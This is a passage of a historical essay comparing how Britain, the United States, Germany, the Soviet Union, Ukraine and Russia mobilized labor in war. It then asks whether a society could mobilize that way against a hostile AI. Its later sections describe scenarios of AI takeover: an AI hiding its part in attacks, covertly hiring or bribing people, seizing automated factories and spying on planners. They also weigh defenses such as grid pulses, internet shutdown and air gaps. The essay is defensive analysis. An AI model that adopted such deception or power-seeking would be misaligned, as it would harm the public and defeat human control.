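British courts sometimes treated workers harshly. By August 1942 the ministry had prosecuted 572 coal miners for absence or persistent lateness, and 115 of them went to prison, according to Hansard (1942). A Soviet worker convicted of the same offense usually stayed in his job on reduced pay. The British law was also unequal. By early 1944, courts had tried 152 employers under the wartime rules and jailed none. When Rhys Davies, a member of Parliament, asked Bevin to explain why, Bevin replied that sentences were a matter for the courts.

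The British government put up with a good deal of disobedience from strikers. A wartime order banned most strikes, but 62 stoppages involving about 17,000 workers were under way during January 1942. The 59,000 working days lost were a tiny share of the national total. In all, the authorities brought 109 cases against 6,281 workers under the rules on strikes and arbitration, according to Hansard (1966). Seventy cases ended in fines, and only one of those also led to prison.

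Britain relied on its power to direct workers into jobs more than its low number of prosecutions suggests. A woman asked by an official to take a job in a shell factory knew that he could order her to go, and she may have agreed for that reason. Bevin refused in 1941 to publish how many women his ministry had directed to new jobs, saying it would not be in the national interest. Still, unlike the Soviet government, Britain got people to obey without convicting a large part of the workforce.

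Food probably helped Britain mobilize with less force. The country imported much of what it ate, and its government made the food needed for health and strength one of its highest shipping priorities. The diet became duller, but bread and potatoes were never rationed during the war, so a worker still hungry after his rations could usually fill up on those. A Soviet worker had to find for himself the half of his food that rations didn't cover, and he often missed work to do it.

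### The United States drafted soldiers and hired workers

The American government drafted men into the army but never conscripted civilians for industry. In January 1944 President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would have allowed it, but none passed. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, wrote afterwards that the country had never had an overall shortage of workers, only local ones.

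The United States could mobilize with less force because it entered the war with idle factories and many people unemployed. Output grew by almost half in three years, and household consumption kept rising. High wages could attract workers to shipyards and aircraft plants, since there were goods to spend the money on. Soviet shops had too little to sell for higher pay to attract workers in the same way.

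American industry also needed fewer workers for each weapon. In 1943 the United States made $38 billion worth of combat munitions, compared with $14 billion for the Soviet Union, even though a smaller share of American workers were in war industry. Even after sending weapons to its allies, the United States could equip its own soldiers far more generously than the Soviet Union could.

Companies were at first harder to mobilize than workers. Many executives resisted switching to war production because they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods, according to Tassava's overview of the American war economy. The government came to rely on controlling contracts and materials, which put pressure on firms rather than employees.

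The American record shows little about what a country must do when it needs 60 percent of its income for war. US military spending peaked at 45 percent of a much larger income, and Harrison judges that the United States never came near the point where taking more workers for the war would have damaged the economy. Nobody knows whether high wages would still have been enough if it had reached that point.

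### Germany used force on other people

Germany had a higher income per head than the Soviet Union, no foreign army on its soil until late 1944, and a great deal of forced labor. By 1944 it held some 7.5 million prisoners of war and civilian workers from abroad. Harrison writes that until the Allied landing in France in June 1944, German labor officials successfully resisted imposing central controls and national service on German workers, preferring to import slave labor. This is slightly overstated, because a 1938 decree had already allowed the state to conscript Germans for priority projects. But the government was much more cautious with its own citizens than with foreigners.

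The number of German women in work barely rose during the war, but it was already high, which weakens the common explanation that the Nazis refused to put women to work. Richard Overy, a historian whom Harrison cites, points out that women made up 36 percent of Germany's workforce on the eve of war, more than Britain's wartime peak of 33 percent. The German government had fewer unemployed women to call on than the British did, though it could have asked more of those it had.

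German civilians also gave up more than historians once believed. In 1988 Harrison described the German economy as full of untouched reserves. Ten years later he concluded that civilian consumption had been cut hard from early in the war, and that any slack came from waste in the military industries. Germany's military share of income, the highest in the table, fits the later view better.

Germany supplied part of its war effort through conquest. By 1942 supplies from abroad came to about a sixth of German national income. The occupiers took 30 to 40 percent of what France, the Netherlands and Norway produced. They got as much food from France as from all the occupied Soviet lands, although Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union partly to feed Germany. While these supplies lasted, German towns had no hunger deaths on the scale of those in the Urals, because people in the occupied countries went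 hungry instead.

Germany mobilized with at least as much force as the Soviet Union, but foreigners bore most of it, and many of them died. Its example also shows that a rich country with no invader at its borders may still use forced labor on a huge scale.

### Did wealth and safety make force unnecessary?

Harrison argues that wealth matters partly because poor countries struggle to feed their towns in wartime. Most people in a poor country grow food, and each farmer has little to spare. When war starts, factories switch to making weapons and have less to sell to farmers, who then have less reason to sell their grain. The towns go hungry and war production falls. A poor state also lacks the officials, shops and transport needed to ration food.

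In the two world wars, poorer states generally collapsed before richer ones. In the first, Russia, the poorest of the three, collapsed before Austria-Hungary, and Austria-Hungary before Germany, the richest. In the second, China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked it in 1937, although China had more people, land and total output than Japan. Britain was small and depended on imported food and fuel, but it kept both flowing.

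The Soviet Union was the exception among poor economies. Harrison attributes its survival to its size, Allied aid, and a system that held the economy together through coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and rationing, and control of the harvest. He does not estimate how much each contributed. Comparison with other countries most clearly supports the importance of the harvest, since the other poor economies broke down when they lost food from the countryside. Unlike a rich country, a poor one that has lost its best farmland cannot squeeze its civilians without starving them.

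Wealth explains the difference in punishment less well. The Soviet government made quitting a crime in June 1940, a year before the invasion, so the invasion cannot have made the law necessary. Soviet courts convicted about 2.1 million people under the decree by December. Britain expected a German landing in the summer of 1940 but jailed almost nobody for leaving work.

Britain's milder methods might not have worked in the Soviet Union, which was poorer. Britain still had unemployed workers to draw on in 1940, while Soviet rearmament had already strained an economy with no spare workers. British workers also had less reason to run away, since few of them lived in dugouts or tents. A three-month sentence might not have kept a starving teenager in a barracks in the Urals, but it is far from clear that a five-year sentence did either, given how few deserters the police caught.

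Neither closeness to the fighting nor central control guaranteed successful mobilization. Italy never spent more than about a quarter of its income on the war, even after the Allies landed there. Historians used to think that countries closer to the fighting mobilized harder because danger made people willing to sacrifice. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States fit that pattern, but Harrison had abandoned the idea by 1998. Japan ran a highly centralized economy and raised its military share by 43 points in two years, almost as much as the Soviet Union, but it did so only in 1944 and collapsed soon afterwards.

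Six great powers are too few to show why some coerced their workers more than others. Britain and the United States were rich, democratic and unoccupied, while the Soviet Union was poor, invaded and a dictatorship. Any of those differences could explain why the Soviet Union jailed so many more workers. Britain also depended heavily on outside help. In 1940 its net imports equaled 17 percent of its national income, and by 1944 almost 40 percent of its armaments came from overseas. Without American supplies, Britain might have had to treat its workers more harshly. The most useful comparison would be a fairly poor democracy that was invaded and still mobilized on a large scale, but there was none in the Second World War.

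### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine comes closest. It had an elected government and was one of the poorest countries in Europe when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Ukrainian government called a general mobilization and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country.

Ukraine was reluctant to draft the young. At first it drafted men only from the age of 27. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower this to 25, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the law until April 2024, after two years of heavy losses. His government then resisted American pressure to lower the age to 18. In 2025 it offered men of 18 to 24 large payments to sign up for a year, and in August it let men up to 22 travel abroad again. It did not generally conscript women. Stalin's army, by contrast, took eighteen-year-olds, and his labor reserve schools took boys of fourteen.

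Ukraine did not rebuild the Soviet system of labor mobilization, in which the state assigned people to factories far from home. Plants that the government classed as critical could exempt some of their workers from the army, and a man who left such a job risked the draft. Ukraine had no law against quitting, but this risk gave him a strong reason to stay, as it had for Soviet fitters. It did not keep women at work, and other employers lost men who were drafted, emigrated or went into hiding.

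Avoiding the army became very common in Ukraine. In January 2026 the new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for about two million men who had avoided the draft. Both figures are round, and the second probably includes many men who had only failed to update their papers. Even so, 200,000 is a large share of armed forces numbering somewhat under a million.

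The government responded with both force and leniency. Recruitment officers stopped men in the street, sometimes violently, which caused widespread anger. But from 2024, soldiers who had gone absent for the first time could return to service without punishment. Stalin's government made a similar offer to labor deserters in 1944, also after threats had failed to bring them back.

In 2022 a large majority of Ukrainians told pollsters that they wanted to fight until victory, but by the summer of 2025 most preferred to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. Wanting negotiations did not mean accepting any terms, and the army kept fighting. The change in opinion suggests that a government relying on consent may find a long war harder than a sudden emergency. In the Soviet Union the hardest period came early, and victories from 1943 gave people reason to expect the war to end.

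Ukraine spent about a third of its national income on the military in 2024, which is very high for a modern state but little more than half the Soviet share in 1942. Its own taxes went mainly to the army, while loans and grants from foreign governments, worth about a fifth of national income that year, paid for much of the rest of the budget, including pensions, teachers and hospitals. Allied aid at its height added about 10 percent to Soviet national income. Ukraine could therefore fight without starving its towns or seizing its harvest, so its experience cannot show whether an elected government could have imposed hardship as severe as the Soviet Union's.

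### Russia since 2022

Russia had far more people and money than Ukraine and used open compulsion only briefly. In September 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country. Over the next three years he avoided a second large call-up and paid men to enlist instead. In July 2024 the city of Moscow raised its signing bonus for contract soldiers to 1.9 million rubles, more than a year and a half of average Russian pay.

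The bonuses drew men from poor regions, but they also competed with the arms plants for workers. Unemployment fell below 3 percent, and factories had to raise wages. Russia could afford the bonuses and the higher wages because its military spending in 2024 was about 7 percent of national income, a ninth of the Soviet share in 1942.

The state also recruited prisoners, who could earn their freedom by fighting, first with the Wagner mercenary company and later in army units. In the 2023 draft of their study of coercion, Lyall and Zhukov collect reports of what happened to many of these men. Commanders sent convicts and conscripts into frontal assaults in which up to 80 percent of a unit became casualties. They also reportedly placed troops behind the line to shoot men who retreated, held soldiers in open pits for breaking discipline, and fired artillery at men trying to surrender.

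Most of these reports come from journalists, captured soldiers, and the Ukrainian and British governments. Captives have reason to say they fought under threat, and both governments had reason to publicize Russian brutality. The accounts agree on the main points, but they cannot show how common such treatment was or how many men would have run without it. Such treatment is not unique to Russia. Lyall estimates that nearly a third of all armies in conventional wars since 1800 have used some kind of unit to stop their own soldiers from retreating.

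Russia paid most of its recruits and reserved its harshest treatment for men at the front, above all convicts. Like Germany, though on a far smaller scale, it used the most force on the people least able to refuse, and spared most of its voters. That approach worked while the war took a small part of the economy. If Russia had needed to spend 60 percent of its income on the war, recruits would have had far less to buy with their bonuses, and the government would have found it much harder to rely on pay instead of force.

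## Could a society today do the same against a hostile AI?

Ukraine and Russia both fought without Soviet methods, but neither had to spend anything like 60 percent of its national income on the war. A country under attack by a hostile AI might have to. A hostile AI would be a system that pursued goals its makers did not intend and tried to take power from people by force or deception. A pessimist could reason as follows:

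1. The Soviet recovery of 1942 depended on extreme coercion and sacrifice.
2. Resisting a hostile AI would demand at least as much.
3. Present-day societies could not supply it, or would refuse to.

If all three premises are true, such a society would probably lose. No published work seems to make this comparison with the Soviet home front, and the writers who come closest to accepting one premise tend to reject another. Harrison comes closest to accepting the first, but he treats coercion as only one of several reasons the Soviet Union survived. The first premise is fairly safe for the squeeze on civilian consumption but doubtful for the long sentences given to workers who ran away.

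Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, compare the AI problem with the Second World War in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that the Allies drafted soldiers, rationed food and mobilized perhaps 60 to 80 million personnel. They put the cost at about $341 billion in 1942 dollars, though that figure is usually given for the United States alone. Many of the people who bore these burdens were in no personal danger from the Axis. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will make great sacrifices once they understand what is at stake, which goes against the third premise.

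Yudkowsky and Soares want people to make the effort before a hostile AI exists. Under the treaty they propose, governments would monitor all powerful AI chips and forbid further work toward superintelligence, AI that outperforms humanity as a whole at almost every mental task. They think this would cost less than 1 percent of what the Allies spent on the war. That estimate seems to leave out the income that countries would give up by not developing AI further. It also leaves out the danger of enforcement, since they would have the treaty powers destroy a forbidden data center even in a country that threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

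In their view, once a superintelligence existed, it would win no matter what people were willing to endure. They would therefore also reject the second premise, which assumes that enough sacrifice could succeed.

### How strong would the enemy be?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody could anticipate. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, made a similar point to BBC Science Focus when he asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

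Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block some of the ways the AI takes over in the book's main story. Simpler AI systems could watch advanced ones for signs of plotting. Inventing the microscopic self-copying factories in the story might be hard even for a superhuman mind, and by then the world might contain billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal.

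In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes how he and two colleagues studied whether an AI could kill everyone. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that engineered diseases or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases might not. To succeed, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks this would be extremely difficult but possible.

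His test sets a high bar, because an AI could defeat a country without killing everyone in it. Germany did not need to exterminate the French to rule France. An AI that controlled the power supply, the banks and most of the weapons could leave people alive and still rule them.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. The panel judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause it, but that they were improving at relevant skills such as working for long periods without supervision.

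The Soviet comparison is useful only for an AI strong enough to threaten the state but weak enough that a huge effort could beat it. Engineers and police could deal with a weaker AI without asking much of the public. Against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a country that starved its civilians to build more weapons would still lose, though more slowly. Nobody knows how wide the range between these two cases is, or how long an AI that was still improving would stay within it.

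### Would people recognize the enemy in time?

Stalin dismissed warnings of a German attack, but once it began nobody doubted who the enemy was. A government could mobilize against an AI only after it had worked out that an AI was responsible for the attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and have begun to take over factories.

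In the first turn the players could not settle on a response because the options conflicted. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it from acting against Taiwan, but if an AI was, they wanted China's help in locking down networks around the world. A government that wrongly blamed China could start a war with the country whose cooperation it most needed.

The week's delay was scripted, so it does not show how long identification would take. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company traced the attack to them about a week later, according to its own technical report. But a more capable system might try to hide its part, or to make the attack look like the work of a foreign state.

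The trouble might also begin without an attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people are most likely to lose control gradually, as AI systems gain influence over the economy, social life and decisions. There would then be no day like 22 June 1941 on which a government could announce an invasion and expect everyone to accept a longer working day. Each step might look like a business decision, but it would leave the government a little less able to act later.

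*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes experts as divided on whether people would detect a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, before it was in control. In a 2023 survey it cites, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Kraus is more hopeful. He finds it implausible that a rogue AI could mount cyberattacks and start a plague without anyone suspecting it, as happens in the book's story, and he expects job losses, scams and other disruption to alarm the public well before such attacks. Some alarm does seem likely, but alarm about lost jobs would not be enough for people to recognize a particular power failure as an act of war.

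### Could a modern society mobilize on that scale?

In 1940 more than half of Soviet workers farmed, and the villages became the main reserve of labor once the towns ran out of workers to recruit. In the richest countries today only a few percent of workers farm, so a government there would have to recruit from shops, restaurants and offices.

Finding enough workers would be easier than training them. Soviet defense industry employed about 6 percent of home-front workers in 1942. The same share of the American workforce today would be about 10 million people, close to the number employed in all of American manufacturing, but retail, hotels and restaurants alone employ roughly three times as many. A boy standing on two boxes could run a lathe in 1942, whereas an advanced chip plant depends on engineers with years of experience. A government also couldn't easily move such a plant. The Khar'kov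 tractor factory was delivering tanks seven weeks after it left Ukraine, while installing a single machine that prints the most advanced chips takes months.

Some modern weapons are much easier to make. Small Ukrainian workshops have used briefly trained workers to assemble very large numbers of drones, though largely from imported parts. How much a country could expand arms output in a few months would depend heavily on its stocks of components and whether foreign suppliers could still deliver.

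Wealth would make a cut in consumption much easier to bear. If Americans today cut their consumption by 40 percent, about the Soviet fall per head, they would return to roughly the level of the 1990s. The Soviet population started so much poorer that the same cut left many without enough to eat. A rich country could also eat the grain that it normally feeds to animals or turns into fuel, a reserve that the Soviet Union lacked.

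City shops hold only a few days' food, but countries store much more. The world ends a typical harvest year with nearly 900 million tonnes of grain in storage, or a little over 100 kilograms per person. If people ate it directly, at 3,400 kilocalories a kilogram, it would feed everyone for almost six months. China holds around half of it, so the rest would last everyone else about three and a half months. Most of this grain is in silos far from cities, and getting it to kitchens takes fuel, electricity, trucks and a working payment system.

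The Soviet government lost two fifths of its people and grain fields, but it kept control of the telegraphs and railways in the rest of the country. A hostile AI could attack systems like these without invading. The players in the RAND exercise feared that an attacker could fatally compromise American systems, and they wanted secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure. They also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could do it.

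*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might fight an AI that had spread around the world. For all three, it assumes a threat so serious that the government would accept severe damage at home.

| Option | How it would work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions at high altitude damage electronics and power grids | Buildings shield the computers inside; other nuclear powers may think they are under attack |
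| Internet shutdown | Operators disrupt the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, or disconnect cables | The internet has many alternative routes; essential services stop |
| Specialized AI | Software hunts down the rogue AI or competes with it for computing power | Unproven; people might lose control of it too |

One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover. He concludes that none of the three options is reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and above all prevent one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also stresses prevention, recommending stronger safety cultures and systems that developers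 make secure from the start.

The Soviets set a precedent for this kind of sacrifice in August 1941, when the retreating Red Army blew up the hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper to keep it from the Germans. The flood killed many people downstream. Vermeer's condition for using an electromagnetic pulse, that it must hurt the enemy more than the defenders, would have applied there too. A modern country that cut off its own power and communications might find that condition hard to meet, particularly if the AI had shielded machines and backup copies.

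Automation has a similar drawback. Robots would spare a government from drafting fourteen-year-olds, but an AI that captured an automated factory could keep it running without any workers.

Keeping plans secret would also be hard. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online forum post, compares the situation to chess in which one player sees every piece and the other sees only his own pieces and his opponent's pawns. An AI that could break into phones and cameras would know what people were planning, so leaders would need secure rooms and channels. The State Defense Committee met without written agendas or minutes, so it would have been difficult to spy on in this way. But mobilizing millions of people takes registers, orders and ration records, which governments now keep on computers. Soviet clerks printed ration cards on newsprint, which made them easy to forge,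 but nobody could have erased them all at once.

Modern societies can therefore endure shortages better than the Soviet Union could, but they are less able to keep working if an enemy gets into their networks. A rich country that has prepared with stored food, manual controls and paper records might be able to do what the Soviet Union did, but an unprepared one may not.

### What the law would allow

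A government that wanted to conscript workers would face fewer legal obstacles than the third premise suggests. The main treaty against forced labor, the International Labour Organization's convention of 1930, exempts work that a state demands in war, famine or flood, or in any situation that endangers the existence or well-being of the population. The last exemption seems to cover an attack by an AI, even if lawyers disputed whether it was a war. Britain ratified the convention in 1931, and Bevin could rely on the exemption for war when he directed workers into jobs.

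The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights contain similar exceptions for emergencies. Both also let governments suspend some rights when the life of the nation is at risk, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Neither treaty permits slavery or torture, even in an emergency, and the covenant also bars suspensions that discriminate solely by race, language or religion.

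These limits would rule out the worst Soviet practices but still allow a good deal of coercion. A government could assign people to jobs, ration food and probably punish those who refused. It could hardly draft workers because of their ethnic origin, as the labor army did. A second labor convention, from 1957, forbids forced labor as labor discipline, as punishment for striking, or as racial or national discrimination, and its text has no wartime exception. Sending a worker to a camp for absence would therefore break it.

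Domestic law varies more. The German constitution lets the government assign people liable for military service to civilian defense work once parliament has declared a state of defense, and lets it restrict their right to leave certain jobs. But the declaration requires an armed attack or the immediate threat of one, and lawyers might argue for days over whether a cyberattack by an AI qualified. Swedish law allows the government to require people aged 16 to 70 to work when the country is on a war footing.

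In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill defense orders first, but it excludes contracts of employment, so he cannot use it to order anyone to take a job. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 does not allow emergency regulations to impose military service or ban strikes. Parliament could change that quickly. In May 1940 it took a single day to give the government power over all people and property.

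### Would people accept the sacrifice?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they sometimes meet people who are certain that the leaders of major countries will never recognize the threat. Polls about war seem to support similar doubts about the public. At the end of 2023, Gallup International, a polling network, asked people in 45 countries whether they would fight for their country. About half said yes, but only about a third did in the European Union. In a similar 2015 poll in 64 countries, 61 percent said yes overall, but only 11 percent did in Japan.

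People's answers about whether they would fight predict their behavior badly. In 1933 the students of the Oxford Union, a debating society, voted by 275 to 153 that they would under no circumstances fight for king and country. Their generation fought the Second World War. In December 2021 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that a third of Ukrainians would resist a Russian invasion with weapons, and about a fifth by other means such as protests and strikes. When the invasion came two months later, so many volunteered that recruiting offices turned some away, but a few years later the army was short of men.

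The polls also don't measure the kind of endurance the Soviet home front required. Most people there never fought, but the state required them to work long hours on little food, often far from home. No major survey measures whether people would accept that, or would go without electricity for months to deny it to an AI. The polls on AI that Yudkowsky and Soares cite are about policy. In one from 2025, 60 percent of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. Supporting a law requires no hardship from a voter, so this is evidence of concern about AI but not much evidence of endurance.

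A threat to all of humanity would not necessarily unite people more than a war between countries does. Arthur Stein, a political scientist who reviewed the research in 1976, found that an outside threat brings a group together only under certain conditions. The group must already have some unity and leaders it will follow, the threat must affect everyone, and people must believe they can do something about it. An attack on power and water supplies would affect everyone, but the other conditions are less certain, especially in a polarized country whose leaders had just admitted they could not shut the system down.

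The COVID-19 pandemic threatened every country at once. At first most people obeyed severe restrictions with little enforcement, but within a year masks and vaccines had become political causes in several countries, and governments had competed for supplies. The virus was far less deadly than a determined enemy would be, so people had less reason to stay united. Unlike the virus, though, an AI could spread rumors and choose which side of a quarrel to encourage.

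Fear of the enemy did much to keep Soviet workers at their posts because Hitler had offered them almost nothing. A hostile AI could avoid that mistake by promising people money, medicine, safety for their families or power over rivals. In Harrison's model of loyalty, the share of people who steal or desert depends heavily on whether the enemy will let them keep what they gain. An AI could make its offers to millions of people at once, privately and in terms that suited each of them. It could also make offers to governments, for example by promising one country victory over another.

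People would have reason to doubt these promises. An AI that expected to grow stronger would soon have no need of its collaborators, and they would have no court or army to enforce the bargain. A Russian peasant who took a landlord's field in 1917 held the land himself, but someone rewarded by an AI would keep the reward only as long as the AI allowed it. If people also believed that the AI meant to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, joining it would make no sense. Much would therefore depend on whether the public believed this. The players in the RAND exercise could not judge the AI's aims because it never communicated.

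However, people don't need to trust an employer who pays them a small sum in advance. Those who take odd jobs online often know little about their employer. An AI could hire one person to rent a warehouse, another to collect a parcel and a third to install equipment, without any of them knowing they were working for an enemy. The AI in Vermeer's account of extinction also needs human help, and he treats persuading people as an obstacle, but money might be enough for jobs like these.

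Patriotism and the threat of prison would do little to stop people who do not know they are helping a hostile AI. Checks on payments, deliveries and laboratory orders would work better, and they would restrict everyone's freedom slightly rather than severely restricting a few people's.

### Would mass labor decide the outcome?

Soviet factories mattered because the war used up tanks, guns and shells faster than almost any country could replace them. It is far from clear that a conflict with an AI would work the same way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which AI systems direct tens of millions of drones that have replaced human soldiers. In such a war, a country would still need industrial output but might need few workers or soldiers. Factories that were already highly automated would matter more than a labor draft.

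If the fighting took place mostly in computer networks, the number of workers would matter even less. The players in the RAND exercise prioritized fast analysis of AI systems, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed plan, none of which requires millions of workers. But the exercise covered only the first week or so of a crisis, and a long war might create different needs.

The players noted that most AI experts work for private companies. A government might well want to conscript them, and labor direction could bring them into the same building, but it could not make them think well. The studies of Soviet soldiers suggest that fear makes people obedient but somewhat reduces their initiative, which engineers need to find a flaw in an unfamiliar system. A frightened engineer also has more reason to hide a mistake.

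Vermeer takes a more hopeful view of defense in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, written with RAND colleague Heitzenrater. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. If so, defenders could base safeguards on barriers that no amount of cleverness can get around, such as a physical gap between a control system and the internet. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum post about RAND's research, adds that safeguards this strong would also stop a person, company or state that tried to seize power with an obedient AI. Building them would take a great deal of skilled work, nearly all of it before the attack.

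Mass labor might matter most after a government had shut down its own networks. People would have to run pumps and substations by hand, unload food without computerized warehouses, carry messages and guard deliveries. Untrained recruits could learn much of this work in days, and some form of compulsory service might be the quickest way to organize it. The work would be meant to keep people fed and warm, whereas the Soviet state let many civilians starve to keep the arms plants going. Starving civilians would make little sense here, because cold and hungry people would be more willing to switch the networks back on.

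Workers could also resist by refusing to work. An AI without enough robots would still depend on people to run power stations, make replacement chips and repair machines, so strikes and sabotage could hurt it more than shelling. Like the Germans in occupied Europe, it would need local labor and have good reason to pay or threaten workers to get it. The defenders' advantage would shrink as robots became able to do more of these jobs.
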